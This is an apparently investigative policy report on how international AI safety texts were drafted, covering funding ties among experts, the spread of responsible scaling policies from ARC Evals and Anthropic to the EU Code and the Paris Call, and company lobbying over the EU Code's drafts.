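As of July 2025, Bengio's panel consisted mainly of officials, government advisers and academics, although Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer. The EU's nominee worked at the European AI Office, which was running the drafting of the EU Code. The panel also included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

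The UK AI Security Institute called the Safety Report "inspired by" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. But no government can hold up a sentence in the Safety Report, as it could in the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

Britain also has less visible influence through the report's secretariat. The 2026 secretariat consisted of nine staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila. It advises the chair on which writers to appoint and coordinates the edits after the panel comments. The UK government (2025) agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a permanent international home for the report.

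A company could not block the Safety Report's text, so it would have to persuade Bengio or his writers to soften it. This protects the report well against open pressure. But because Bengio, as chair, picks the writers, it protects the report much less against a bias that he and most of them share.

### Where the money came from

The EU Code's experts were unpaid, so their employers and grants in effect paid for their time. For some of them, part of that money can be traced to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

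GovAI, where Anderljung works, is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to it from 2020 to February 2025, worth about $13 million. It recommended another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to *GovAI* (2025), a page from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. The 2024 grants came to $3.5 million, some of it spread over three years, or roughly $117,000 for each of GovAI's 30 full-time staff. GovAI would probably have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy, though these figures don't give the funder's exact share of its budget.

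| Recipient | Known grants from Open Philanthropy | Connection with the texts |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Over $15 million in 2023; $2.5 million in 2025 | Reviewed the 2026 Safety Report |
| GovAI | At least $15.8 million, 2020 to June 2025 | Anderljung (EU Code); a writer for both Safety Reports |
| Oxford's AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million | Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the EU Code |
| Mila | $4.4 million in two grants, one of them from 2017 | Bengio; part of the Safety Report's secretariat |
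| Epoch AI | $4.1 million in 2025 | A writer for both Safety Reports |
| Good Ancestors Policy | $0.6 million | Reviewed the 2026 Safety Report |
| Carnegie Endowment | $0.4 million in April 2025, for two years | A writer, a senior adviser and a reviewer for the 2026 Safety Report |

The Oxford, Epoch and Good Ancestors figures come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants for work on the risks of advanced AI.

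Not all of this money reached the people who worked on the texts. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) describes a grant for a project led by Matt Sheehan, who is not among the Safety Report's named contributors. The Carnegie staff who did contribute may not have received any of that grant. GovAI, by contrast, received general support, which an organisation can spend on any of its staff.

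Mila's case is mixed too. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) that $1.6 million of its $2.4 million grant was for Bengio and colleagues at his university, over four years. It set the amount at $400,000 a year because Bengio had said he could not usefully spend more on safety research. It also thought Mila was already fairly well funded. Byline Times reported that David Krueger, who later joined the UK Taskforce, had studied under Bengio and helped to obtain the grant. Open Philanthropy gave Mila a further $2 million for safety research. Google had given Mila more than twice as much as both grants together, so if donations bought loyalty, Mila would have been more loyal to Google.

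Bengio's newer organisation, LawZero, depends more heavily on donors. The nonprofit, which aims to build safer AI systems, started in June 2025 with about $30 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) named Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, among its backers. A grant from the Gates Foundation later took the total above $35 million, according to LawZero. Bengio must have been raising some of the money while he was still working on the EU Code, which came out five weeks after the launch.

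Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave away roughly $35 million in 2025. The same few funders repeatedly appear together. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI thanked Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET, which has itself received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy.

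Governments also pay for part of this work, as Britain does for the Safety Report. In February 2026 Canada signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, The Logic reported, though nobody announced an amount. Public money shifts some of an expert's dependence from AI company shareholders to governments that want AI investment.

### What the funders own

Three of the donors above invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its 2021 funding round, Moskovitz joined that round, and Schmidt also invested, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that now makes AI safety grants as Macroscopic Ventures, was another investor. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million. Its stake later sold for $884 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

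By June 2026, Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, a tenth of one per cent of the company would be worth almost $1 billion. The early investors may have sold or given away some of their shares, and later funding rounds will have diluted the rest. Most of the rise in Anthropic's value also came after the EU Code was finished. But the donors' stake in its success was no longer small by the time Bengio's team published the 2026 Safety Report.

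People, as well as money, moved from Open Philanthropy, the main funder, to AI labs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, had joined Anthropic by February 2025. He had no named role in the EU Code or the Safety Report, but his move showed others in the field that such a career was possible.

The connection may soon become more direct. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of the company's executives and a likely main channel for new donations once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that possible recipients were nervous about relying on such money after FTX's collapse, when some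 grantees had to return their grants. The expected donations can't have shaped a text published in 2025 unless its drafters foresaw them, but they will make it harder to call the next group of experts independent of Anthropic.

The records only partly show whether the EU Code's drafters were free to displease the labs. Published grants connect at least three of the nine safety experts (Anderljung, Bengio and Ziosi) with organisations that took money from Anthropic investors. Bengio also had a professorship to fall back on. Anderljung's employer was more exposed to pressure from funders, although its donor was a shareholder's foundation, not Anthropic itself. This assessment excludes anything that nonprofits earn from the labs themselves.

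### What a shared funder can prove

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Industry-funded studies reached conclusions favourable to the product about a third more often than other studies. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap.

This is still an association. Manufacturers may mostly pay to test drugs they already have good reason to think will work, in which case their studies would look better even if the funding didn't influence them.

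Heres and colleagues (2006) came closer to isolating the effect of funding by looking at trials that compared one antipsychotic drug with another. In 90% of the trials that a drug company sponsored, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs therefore contradicted each other when rival companies paid for them. A company's skill at choosing good drugs can't explain this, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. Something about the sponsorship, such as the choice of doses or the way researchers wrote up the results, must have made a difference.

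No one has a comparable set of results for AI safety texts. There is only one EU Code, which the nine safety experts published jointly. The working groups can't be compared like rival trials either, because one wrote about safeguards and another about internal governance. Coefficient Giving also differs from a drug company because it doesn't sell the product, and Moskovitz has pledged any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.

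Shared careers and funders can prove that influence was possible, but not that anyone wrote a clause differently because of a grant. They can also show that the drafters knew each other, that a funder could have put pressure on some of them, and that officials should not treat their agreement as several independent opinions.

### A small field with few funders

A rival explanation is that almost everyone qualified to write these texts knows the others and has received money from the same funders. Coefficient Giving gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than ten times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A government that wanted people experienced in testing models for dangerous abilities would have struggled to find many whom Coefficient Giving had never funded.

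A count of funded experts means little unless it is compared with how common such funding is among suitable candidates. If 60 of every 100 suitable candidates had received money from Coefficient Giving, a random choice of thirteen would include about eight funded experts. Only a number well above eight would suggest that something other than chance was favouring them. Making this comparison for the EU Code would require the Commission to publish at least the anonymous details of everyone who applied to be a chair.

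Some evidence suggests that agreement came before the money. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to Mila, it noted "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own. But the same document also gave grantees a reason to stay in agreement, because Open Philanthropy expected not to renew the grant if Bengio spent half or more of it on research that the funder did not find promising. Bengio could easily have done without the money, but a young researcher whose whole salary came from such a grant would have had more reason to avoid disagreeing with the funder.

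### Comparing experts on the same clause

A better test would ask experts with and without this funding about the same clause. The interests of Anthropic and its investors should differ on that clause from the public's, or at least from those of other companies. The clause on insider threats, where the Code was stricter than Anthropic's own standard, would work. Asking whether companies must assess large-scale discrimination would instead test the outlook that safety experts share.

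The experts would have to answer privately. The two groups would also need similar training, because a biosecurity specialist and a discrimination lawyer will disagree whoever pays them. Nine drafters are too few for this comparison. The EU's scientific panel is more promising because it has 60 members and their declarations of interests are published.

Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the opinion or the grant came first. Researchers could check what each expert had written before receiving any money. If Coefficient Giving released its scores, they could also compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one. If the winners later moved towards positions that suited the funder or its investments and the others did not, the money probably had an effect.

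Even if the funder changed nobody's views, it could still have affected the texts. A donor who pays for 50 more people to work on loss of control, and none to work on workplace discrimination, changes which experts a government finds.

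## How did an evaluation nonprofit's template become an international commitment?

Several of the texts include the idea that an AI company should name dangerous abilities in advance and tie each of them to a safeguard or a halt. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, published a description of this idea in September 2023, and by 2025 it was the core of the EU Code's safety chapter. It is fairly easy to see from the documents how the idea changed, but harder to find out who carried it from one to the next, because governments rarely name their drafters.

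### Who had the idea first?

ARC Evals called its version a responsible scaling policy. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable than any before them. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group asked each developer to settle five things:

- limits: which signs of dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue
- protections: which safeguards it needs to contain the risk
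- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs
- response: whether it will pause if it can't improve its safeguards quickly
- accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

One of the group's examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the biology of making a weapon. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would have to stop developing further models with that ability until its security improved.

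Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, and put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50% on tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to pause scaling, delay new models or both if its safety measures fell behind.

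Anthropic published first, but in its announcement it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its policy. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. METR's Chris Painter later dated the idea to early 2023, which fits this account. Companies don't often give away credit for an invention, so the acknowledgement is believable. Anthropic also had something to gain from it, though, because rules look less self-serving when a nonprofit thought of them.

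ARC Evals proposed the idea and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, as AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?* confirms. Credit for the details is much harder to divide. The scheme of levels seems to have been Anthropic's own, but Anthropic developed its self-replication tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, so the nonprofit helped decide when the company would have to act. ARC Evals also thanked Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Anthropic's president, for help with framing and language. "Nonprofit-originated" fairly describes the basic idea, but neither that label nor "company-originated" is accurate for the first working version.

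### From a British menu to a pledge in Seoul

The British government took part in this discussion early on. ARC Evals' page links to a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, and Anthropic wrote that it had also drawn on policy proposals emerging in the UK, the EU and the US. Donelan's department ran the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had Christiano on its advisory board and ARC Evals among its partners. The idea most likely reached government through them, but there is no public record of Christiano or ARC Evals drafting anything for the department.

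On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, the department published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The paper offered companies nine sets of practices, the first called "responsible capability scaling". That name is the clearest trace of ARC Evals' work in a government text. The department named no drafters and presented the paper as a menu of possible practices, not government policy.

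On 26 October, the day before the British paper came out, ARC Evals reworded its page because some readers had worried that people would take its policies for a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause. The group now described the policies as designed to be a first step for labs, "rather than designed for policymakers". Anthropic, by contrast, said in its *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was "heartened" by the British government's support and would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

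Anthropic and METR both wanted more companies to adopt safety policies, and the Seoul commitments came close to achieving that in May 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies, and Google DeepMind released its own four days before the summit. The other signatories were promising to write something that these three already had. It remains unclear who wrote the pledge. Since Anthropic and METR both wanted this outcome, the result doesn't show which of them, if either, supplied the words.

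| Text | Who sets the limit | What happens when a model crosses it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' description, September 2023 | The developer, with chances for outsiders to criticise | It pauses further gains in ability until its safeguards catch up, with an exception if rivals race ahead | A nonprofit's proposal |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Anthropic | It pauses scaling, delays new models or both | One company's promise |
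| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | The developer | It applies safeguards chosen in advance, and prepares to pause if they are not in place | Suggestions |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The developer, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" | It follows a process set out in advance and, in the extreme, does not develop or deploy the model | A voluntary pledge |
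| EU Code, July 2025 | The developer, which must justify the limit to the AI Office | It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable; otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |

The developer sets the limit in all five texts. The role of governments grew from none in 2023, to an optional say in Seoul, and then to a regulator's power to read the company's reasoning and object to it.

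The kind of limit changed too. ARC Evals wanted developers to name specific observations about a model's abilities. Under the Seoul commitments, companies can also define their thresholds by estimated risk, safeguards or how people will use the model. This makes sense because a dangerous ability matters less in a model with strong safeguards. But outsiders can check a test score much more easily than a company's opinion that the remaining risk is tolerable.

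The halt also became narrower. Under ARC Evals' proposal, a company that crossed a limit without adequate safeguards would stop making its AI more capable in general. The Seoul signatories promised only that they would not develop or deploy the model concerned. A company could presumably shelve one model, start training another and still keep its promise.

The Seoul pledge omits an exception that ARC Evals had included, along with the disclosure requirement attached to it. ARC Evals had allowed a company to continue past its limit in some circumstances, if it thought that rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, such as lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Removing the exception appears to make the Seoul text stricter,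 but a company under pressure from rivals could abandon a voluntary pledge anyway, so the loss of the disclosure requirement may matter more.

The Seoul commitments added a deadline for every signatory, which Anthropic's policy could not provide. Each signatory also had to explain how outsiders, if any, took part in judging its framework. Companies that had never written down a limit now had to publish one.

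### A limit that its author can move

The main criticism of these policies is that companies write their own limits and can rewrite them. Anthropic has done so several times. In its first policy, it promised "a robust insider threat detection program" as part of the security for its existing models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Based on its date, it appears to be the revision that Siméon Campos criticised for leaving insiders out of the security standard for more dangerous models. These were different promises, so Anthropic did not necessarily break the first one, but no outsider had to approve the change. By February 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.0.

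A company can have good reasons to revise its policy, since a fixed one would soon be useless for models its writers had not foreseen. Anthropic said from the start that it was "building the airplane while flying it" and would define the higher levels as it went along. It committed to defining level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, so that it would not set a limit it had already passed. But because the company decides on its own revisions, it is hard to tell whether a change corrects the policy or excuses the company from following it.

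ARC Evals accepted much of this criticism in advance. It expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", but argued that companies could adopt such policies quickly and learn which tests and safeguards worked. Regulators could then, it argued, use that experience and hire the people who had it. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post, went further. It argued that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies were concrete and "basically necessary" as a first step.

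The evidence from the EU Code for this defence is mixed. The template's form carried over, and within two years of ARC Evals' post, companies were signing up to a "safety and security framework" that a regulator could inspect. ARC Evals had also predicted that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, and the Code's drafters did, for example on insider threats.

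The Code requires each company to define measurable levels of risk and justify them, but the limits did not carry over, and the company still decides which level is too high. Two signatories could find the same ability in their models and reach opposite decisions about release. The AI Office can challenge either decision, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments. To do this well, the office needs people who can argue with a lab about its own model, and the nine safety experts warned in 2025 that it had too few.

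Binding rules probably did not need the companies' template either. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's duties for the most capable models in December 2023, when most developers had no such policy. The template helped the drafters with the details of compliance, but the legal duty came from legislators. Without the template, the drafters might have borrowed more from aviation or nuclear power, where regulators have more say in what is safe enough, or written something vaguer that companies could satisfy more easily. ARC Evals' defence is therefore right about the speed and detail of regulation, but it is unproven that companies' voluntary policies made regulation possible.

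Governments had a chance to take over setting the limits at the Paris summit in February 2025. TVC News reported that governments and companies had agreed at Seoul to use the Paris summit to define thresholds requiring an international response, but that Paris "went the other way". Companies had written their safety frameworks in time for the summit, but according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participants who wanted to present them had to do so in hotels around the city.

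Segerie (2026), of the French safety group CeSIA, lists a March 2026 workshop in London where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs compared their risk thresholds and discussed harmonising them. After two and a half years with a common template, the labs evidently still did not have common thresholds.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

By 2026 some companies were openly asking governments to do more. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI safety should not be left to tech companies and that countries needed an international forum to draw up guardrails, SecurityWeek reported. On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris or by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

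The French presidency's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), names no drafter. The signatories refer to what "today's discussions" had highlighted, but the presidency released the text that same evening, so officials had presumably written most of it beforehand. Someone was still editing it late in the process, since the French version includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without that word.

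The list of signatories also changed. Canada listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and Campos's organisation, SaferAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed no civil society groups and only nine companies, with Japan's Sakana AI no longer among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

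The signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork and promised three things:

- a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with public results in a standard format where these are not sensitive
- clearer responsibility, including ways for developers to shut down models under their control, even during training
- faster warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

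The EU Code's drafters had wanted the whistleblower promise and lost it, although the promise in Paris came from governments. The shutdown promise covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. Developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep much the same arrangements.

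The Paris Call lacks the first half of ARC Evals' idea. It requires companies to be able to switch a model off but sets no point at which they must do so. Seoul's signatories had at least promised to set one themselves.

The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This could let those authorities set the limits instead of the companies, but it could also change very little, because an authority might recognise the frameworks that companies have already written, and some countries have no relevant standards.

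CeSIA said that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed to the absence of shared risk limits. The criticism fits what the group had been asking for. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, CeSIA's newsletter on a French opinion survey, reported broad public support for international red lines, compulsory independent audits and incident reporting, and stronger legal liability for AI providers. The Paris Call has no red lines, and its provisions on audits and liability are much weaker than those measures.

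CeSIA is close to the people who developed the template, having held an event with METR and GovAI at the 2025 Paris summit. LawZero and SaferAI nevertheless signed the Paris Call, so groups with similar concerns and many of the same contacts disagreed about whether a text without limits was worth supporting. At least one of them criticised it publicly the day after the labs signed.

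## Who changed the EU Code between its drafts?

The writing of the EU Code is better documented than that of the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul commitments. Its drafters published three drafts before the final text, and Germany's lobbying register contains papers that Google and Microsoft sent to German politicians and officials during that time. Readers can compare the companies' requests with the resulting text, though it is harder to tell whether the requests caused the changes the companies wanted.

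### How to trace a change

The method has four steps:

1. Compare successive versions and note where the wording changed.
2. Match each change to submissions dated between the two versions.
3. Look for wording in the new version that also appears in a submission.
4. Ask who else wanted the same change, and who wanted the opposite.

A match between a company's request and a change in the next draft does not prove that the company caused the change. The drafters may have planned it already, somebody else may have asked for it, or the Commission's lawyers may have insisted. In the joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, for example, companies asked the drafters to drop large-scale discrimination from the compulsory risks, and the drafters did so in the third draft. But the companies were answering a question from the chairs' own feedback form. In April 2025, in *Key Considerations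 on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft repeated the argument almost word for word, this time against including harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation stayed in the final Code, so the argument alone can't explain why discrimination was dropped.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, found identical passages in papers by Google and Microsoft. This is good evidence that the two rivals coordinated, but it doesn't show that the Code's drafters copied from either of them.

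The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because a company can make its case in a meeting and leave no paper behind.

### Who could reach the drafters

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs worked in four groups. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance, but only for models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice, so the Commission could influence the text from the start.

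| Version | Published | Deadline for comments | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Set out the structure, with little detail |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Added detail and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Removed the indicators and simplified the text |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | Split the text into three chapters |

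Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period on the second ran over Christmas. Even so, the drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 15 American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes organisers had promised. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis.

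Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could use the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept because, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national governments, while the chairs only planned to invite civil society to additional ones.

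These companies had separate workshops because they would have to carry out the measures and knew which were technically feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. But a fair compromise would have given the other participants the minutes and an earlier workshop.

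In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did in number, but not in access. Google also described the drafters differently to different audiences. On 17 February, it told the German finance ministry in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that members of civil society led the working groups, and told members of the German parliament in a one-page paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, that scientists and academic experts led them.

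### Changes the drafters credited to companies

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contains the best evidence of company influence. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it, including Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, added boxes explaining many of their changes, and in some they name model providers as the source.

One of these changes was to the deadline for the safety report that a company must write about each model. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the same 13 people had wanted companies to send the report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The second draft allowed companies to send it on the day of release but encouraged them to send it two weeks earlier. The drafters explained that companies had worried an earlier deadline might suggest they needed approval.

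This is a real concession, and the drafters made it two months before Meta announced that it would not sign. It counts against the view that the experts made concessions only when the Commission forced them to. The companies had a legal point, because the AI Act does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. But the AI Office could have read a report in advance without having the power to block a release.

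The boxes aren't completely reliable, though. The first draft already let companies remove sensitive commercial information from these reports, in almost the same words, but the drafters also wrote that they had eased the rules this way after providers complained about having to publish the reports. They actually added permission to publish "similar documents", such as the model cards that companies already produce. The drafters may have wanted to show the companies that they were listening.

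### The performance indicators

A key performance indicator (KPI) was a piece of evidence that would help the AI Office check whether a company had kept a promise. The first draft contained none. The drafters said this was only because they lacked time, and suggested using "a multitude of KPIs" for severe risks.

The second draft had dozens of indicators. A company would, for instance, keep a list of the piracy websites that its software avoided, publish its safety reports within five days of releasing a model, and record how long it took to act on a whistleblower's report. The drafters called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments.

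Three papers in Germany's Lobbyregister cover this period. The register's entries for Microsoft (*Microsoft Deutschland GmbH*, 2025) and Google show who filed the papers and when.

| Paper | Author | Sent to | Request on indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* | Microsoft | Economy ministry, 10 February 2025 | Streamline them and focus on outcomes |
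| *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* | Google | Finance ministry, 17 February 2025 | Stop prescribing how companies reach a goal, because the indicators "set perverse incentives" |
| *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* | Unnamed model providers; filed by Google | Ministry for digital affairs, 25 February 2025 | Remove several of them and relax others |

Two weeks after the last of these papers, the drafters published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) without any indicators. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version, which also had none.

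The timing fits company influence, which could have reached the drafters through the German government. The papers went to German ministries, and the drafters met with representatives of EU governments. Google's entry also lists a 102-page paper sent to the economy ministry on 15 January. That was the last day for comments on the second draft, so the paper was probably a copy of Google's full comments to the drafters.

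However, the drafters removed every indicator, which the companies had not requested in any of the three papers. This suggests the drafters had another reason as well. They said they wanted to simplify the Code, and the Commission was then trying to reduce administrative burdens across EU law. The indicators were also removed from the copyright section, so the safety experts did not make this decision alone.

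Some of the indicators were of little use. For example, one indicator that a company had met its duty to have a copyright policy was a single document setting out the policy. Others, such as the five-day deadline for publishing safety reports, would have made it easier to catch a company breaking its commitments. The drafters could have kept a few strong indicators and dropped the rest without going against the companies' own requests.

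### Whistleblower protection

The drafters first strengthened whistleblower protection and later removed most of it. Under the first draft, signatories would commit to setting up reporting channels, giving "appropriate whistleblowing protections", and telling employees about any AI Office mailbox for complaints.

The second draft was much more specific about whistleblowing. Companies with more than 50 employees would have to acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and protect the whistleblower from dismissal, demotion or harassment. These rules came from the EU's existing whistleblower directive. The drafters also encouraged smaller companies to adopt similar protections, and included anonymous channels for concerns about the riskiest models among their suggested indicators. They explained that "a variety of stakeholders" had wanted the main legal duties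 repeated in the Code.

The final Code no longer has a separate commitment on whistleblowing. Telling staff about whistleblower policies and not retaliating against them now appear only as examples of a healthy attitude to risk within a company.

The papers that Google and Microsoft filed in Germany do not support Siméon Campos's guess that a large company had pushed for the cut. Google's two short papers, the companies' joint paper, and Microsoft's February and April papers do not mention whistleblowing. The April paper matters most because it covers the draft from which the commitment was later cut. Microsoft used five pages to object to points as small as the academic qualifications of a company's testers, so it would probably have raised whistleblowing if it had cared much about it. The papers do not show what other companies wanted or said in private.

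A legal objection is at least as likely an explanation. In the first draft, the chairs and vice-chairs described the Code as guidance on Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of model providers. Article 87 covers whistleblowing by applying the existing directive to breaches of the Act. A Commission lawyer could reasonably have asked why a voluntary code should repeat a binding law that lies outside its scope.

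If so, the experts lost this point to the Commission, not to a company. Their July statement fits that reading, since in it they asked the AI Office for a whistleblower channel that resembles the mailbox in their first draft and that only the AI Office could create.

### Copyright

Specialists in copyright law, not AI safety experts, led the work on the Code's copyright section. If ties to AI companies made drafters more lenient, the companies should have won fewer concessions in that section than in the safety section.

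EU law lets companies copy works for "text and data mining", which includes collecting material to train a model, unless the owner has opted out. Website owners often opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The Code's drafters had to turn this law into practical steps.

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Company request | Final Code |
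|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check datasets from other firms | "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract | Seek assurances, check that they are plausible, and sample some datasets | Remove (Microsoft and joint paper) | No such duty |
| Use only works they can lawfully access | "ensure that they have lawful access" | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | Remove (Microsoft and joint paper) | Do not get around paywalls and similar barriers |
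| Avoid pirate websites | "reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources" | Exclude "widely known" piracy sites | Narrow (joint paper) | Exclude sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers |
| Stop models from reproducing works | "encouraged to avoid an overfitting" | "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | Leave it mostly to firms that build products on the model (joint paper) | Use technical safeguards against infringing output |
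| Hear complaints from copyright owners | "encouraged to designate a single point of contact" | "commit to designating a point of contact" | Doubted the need for it (joint paper) | Have a contact point and accept complaints |

(Overfitting here means that a model has learned its training material so closely that it can reproduce it.)

The companies' clearest win was on datasets. In February, Microsoft and the joint paper both called for the removal of Measure 2.3, which contained the duty on datasets, and of Measure 2.4 on lawful access. Both said that companies would otherwise have to "proactively demonstrate proof of compliance". Google's own briefing was milder and asked only for "reasonable efforts". The third draft roughly met Google's request, with a promise to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data. The final Code dropped the duty, as Microsoft and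 the joint paper had asked.

Corporate Europe Observatory slightly overstated the change when it presented the third draft's "reasonable efforts" as a retreat from strict due diligence, because the first two drafts already used the word "reasonable" for this duty. The bigger loss in practice was that companies no longer had to question a supplier's assurances or test samples of the data.

The drafters resisted some of the companies' requests, even late in the process. The third draft weakened the duty on infringing output from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts", the phrase the companies wanted for another copyright duty, but the final Code requires technical safeguards. It also keeps the contact point for complaints and the second draft's rule that a company must forbid its customers from using the model to infringe copyright.

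Like some companies, COMMUNIA (2025), which defends the public's right to use creative works, wanted narrower duties. It called some of the second draft's copyright measures "unduly broad". Copyright owners wanted broader duties. In one of their *Joint letters* to the Commission, creators and rights holders complained that the second draft "moves further away from meeting the objectives of the Act". The Börsenverein (2025), which represents the German book trade, said that the third draft settled open legal questions against authors' interests. No draft could have satisfied all these groups, and some retreat from the second draft could have been an honest attempt at balance.

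Still, the copyright specialists dropped one of the main duties that companies attacked and reduced another to a much narrower promise. The safety experts conceded less on some equally large requests. They kept both the commitment on internal responsibility and detailed rules against model theft, although the companies had asked in their joint paper for two measures on theft to be removed entirely.

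Reporting "near misses", incidents that almost caused serious harm, was mandatory in the first draft and only suggested in the second. By April it was mandatory again, and Microsoft was objecting to the requirement.

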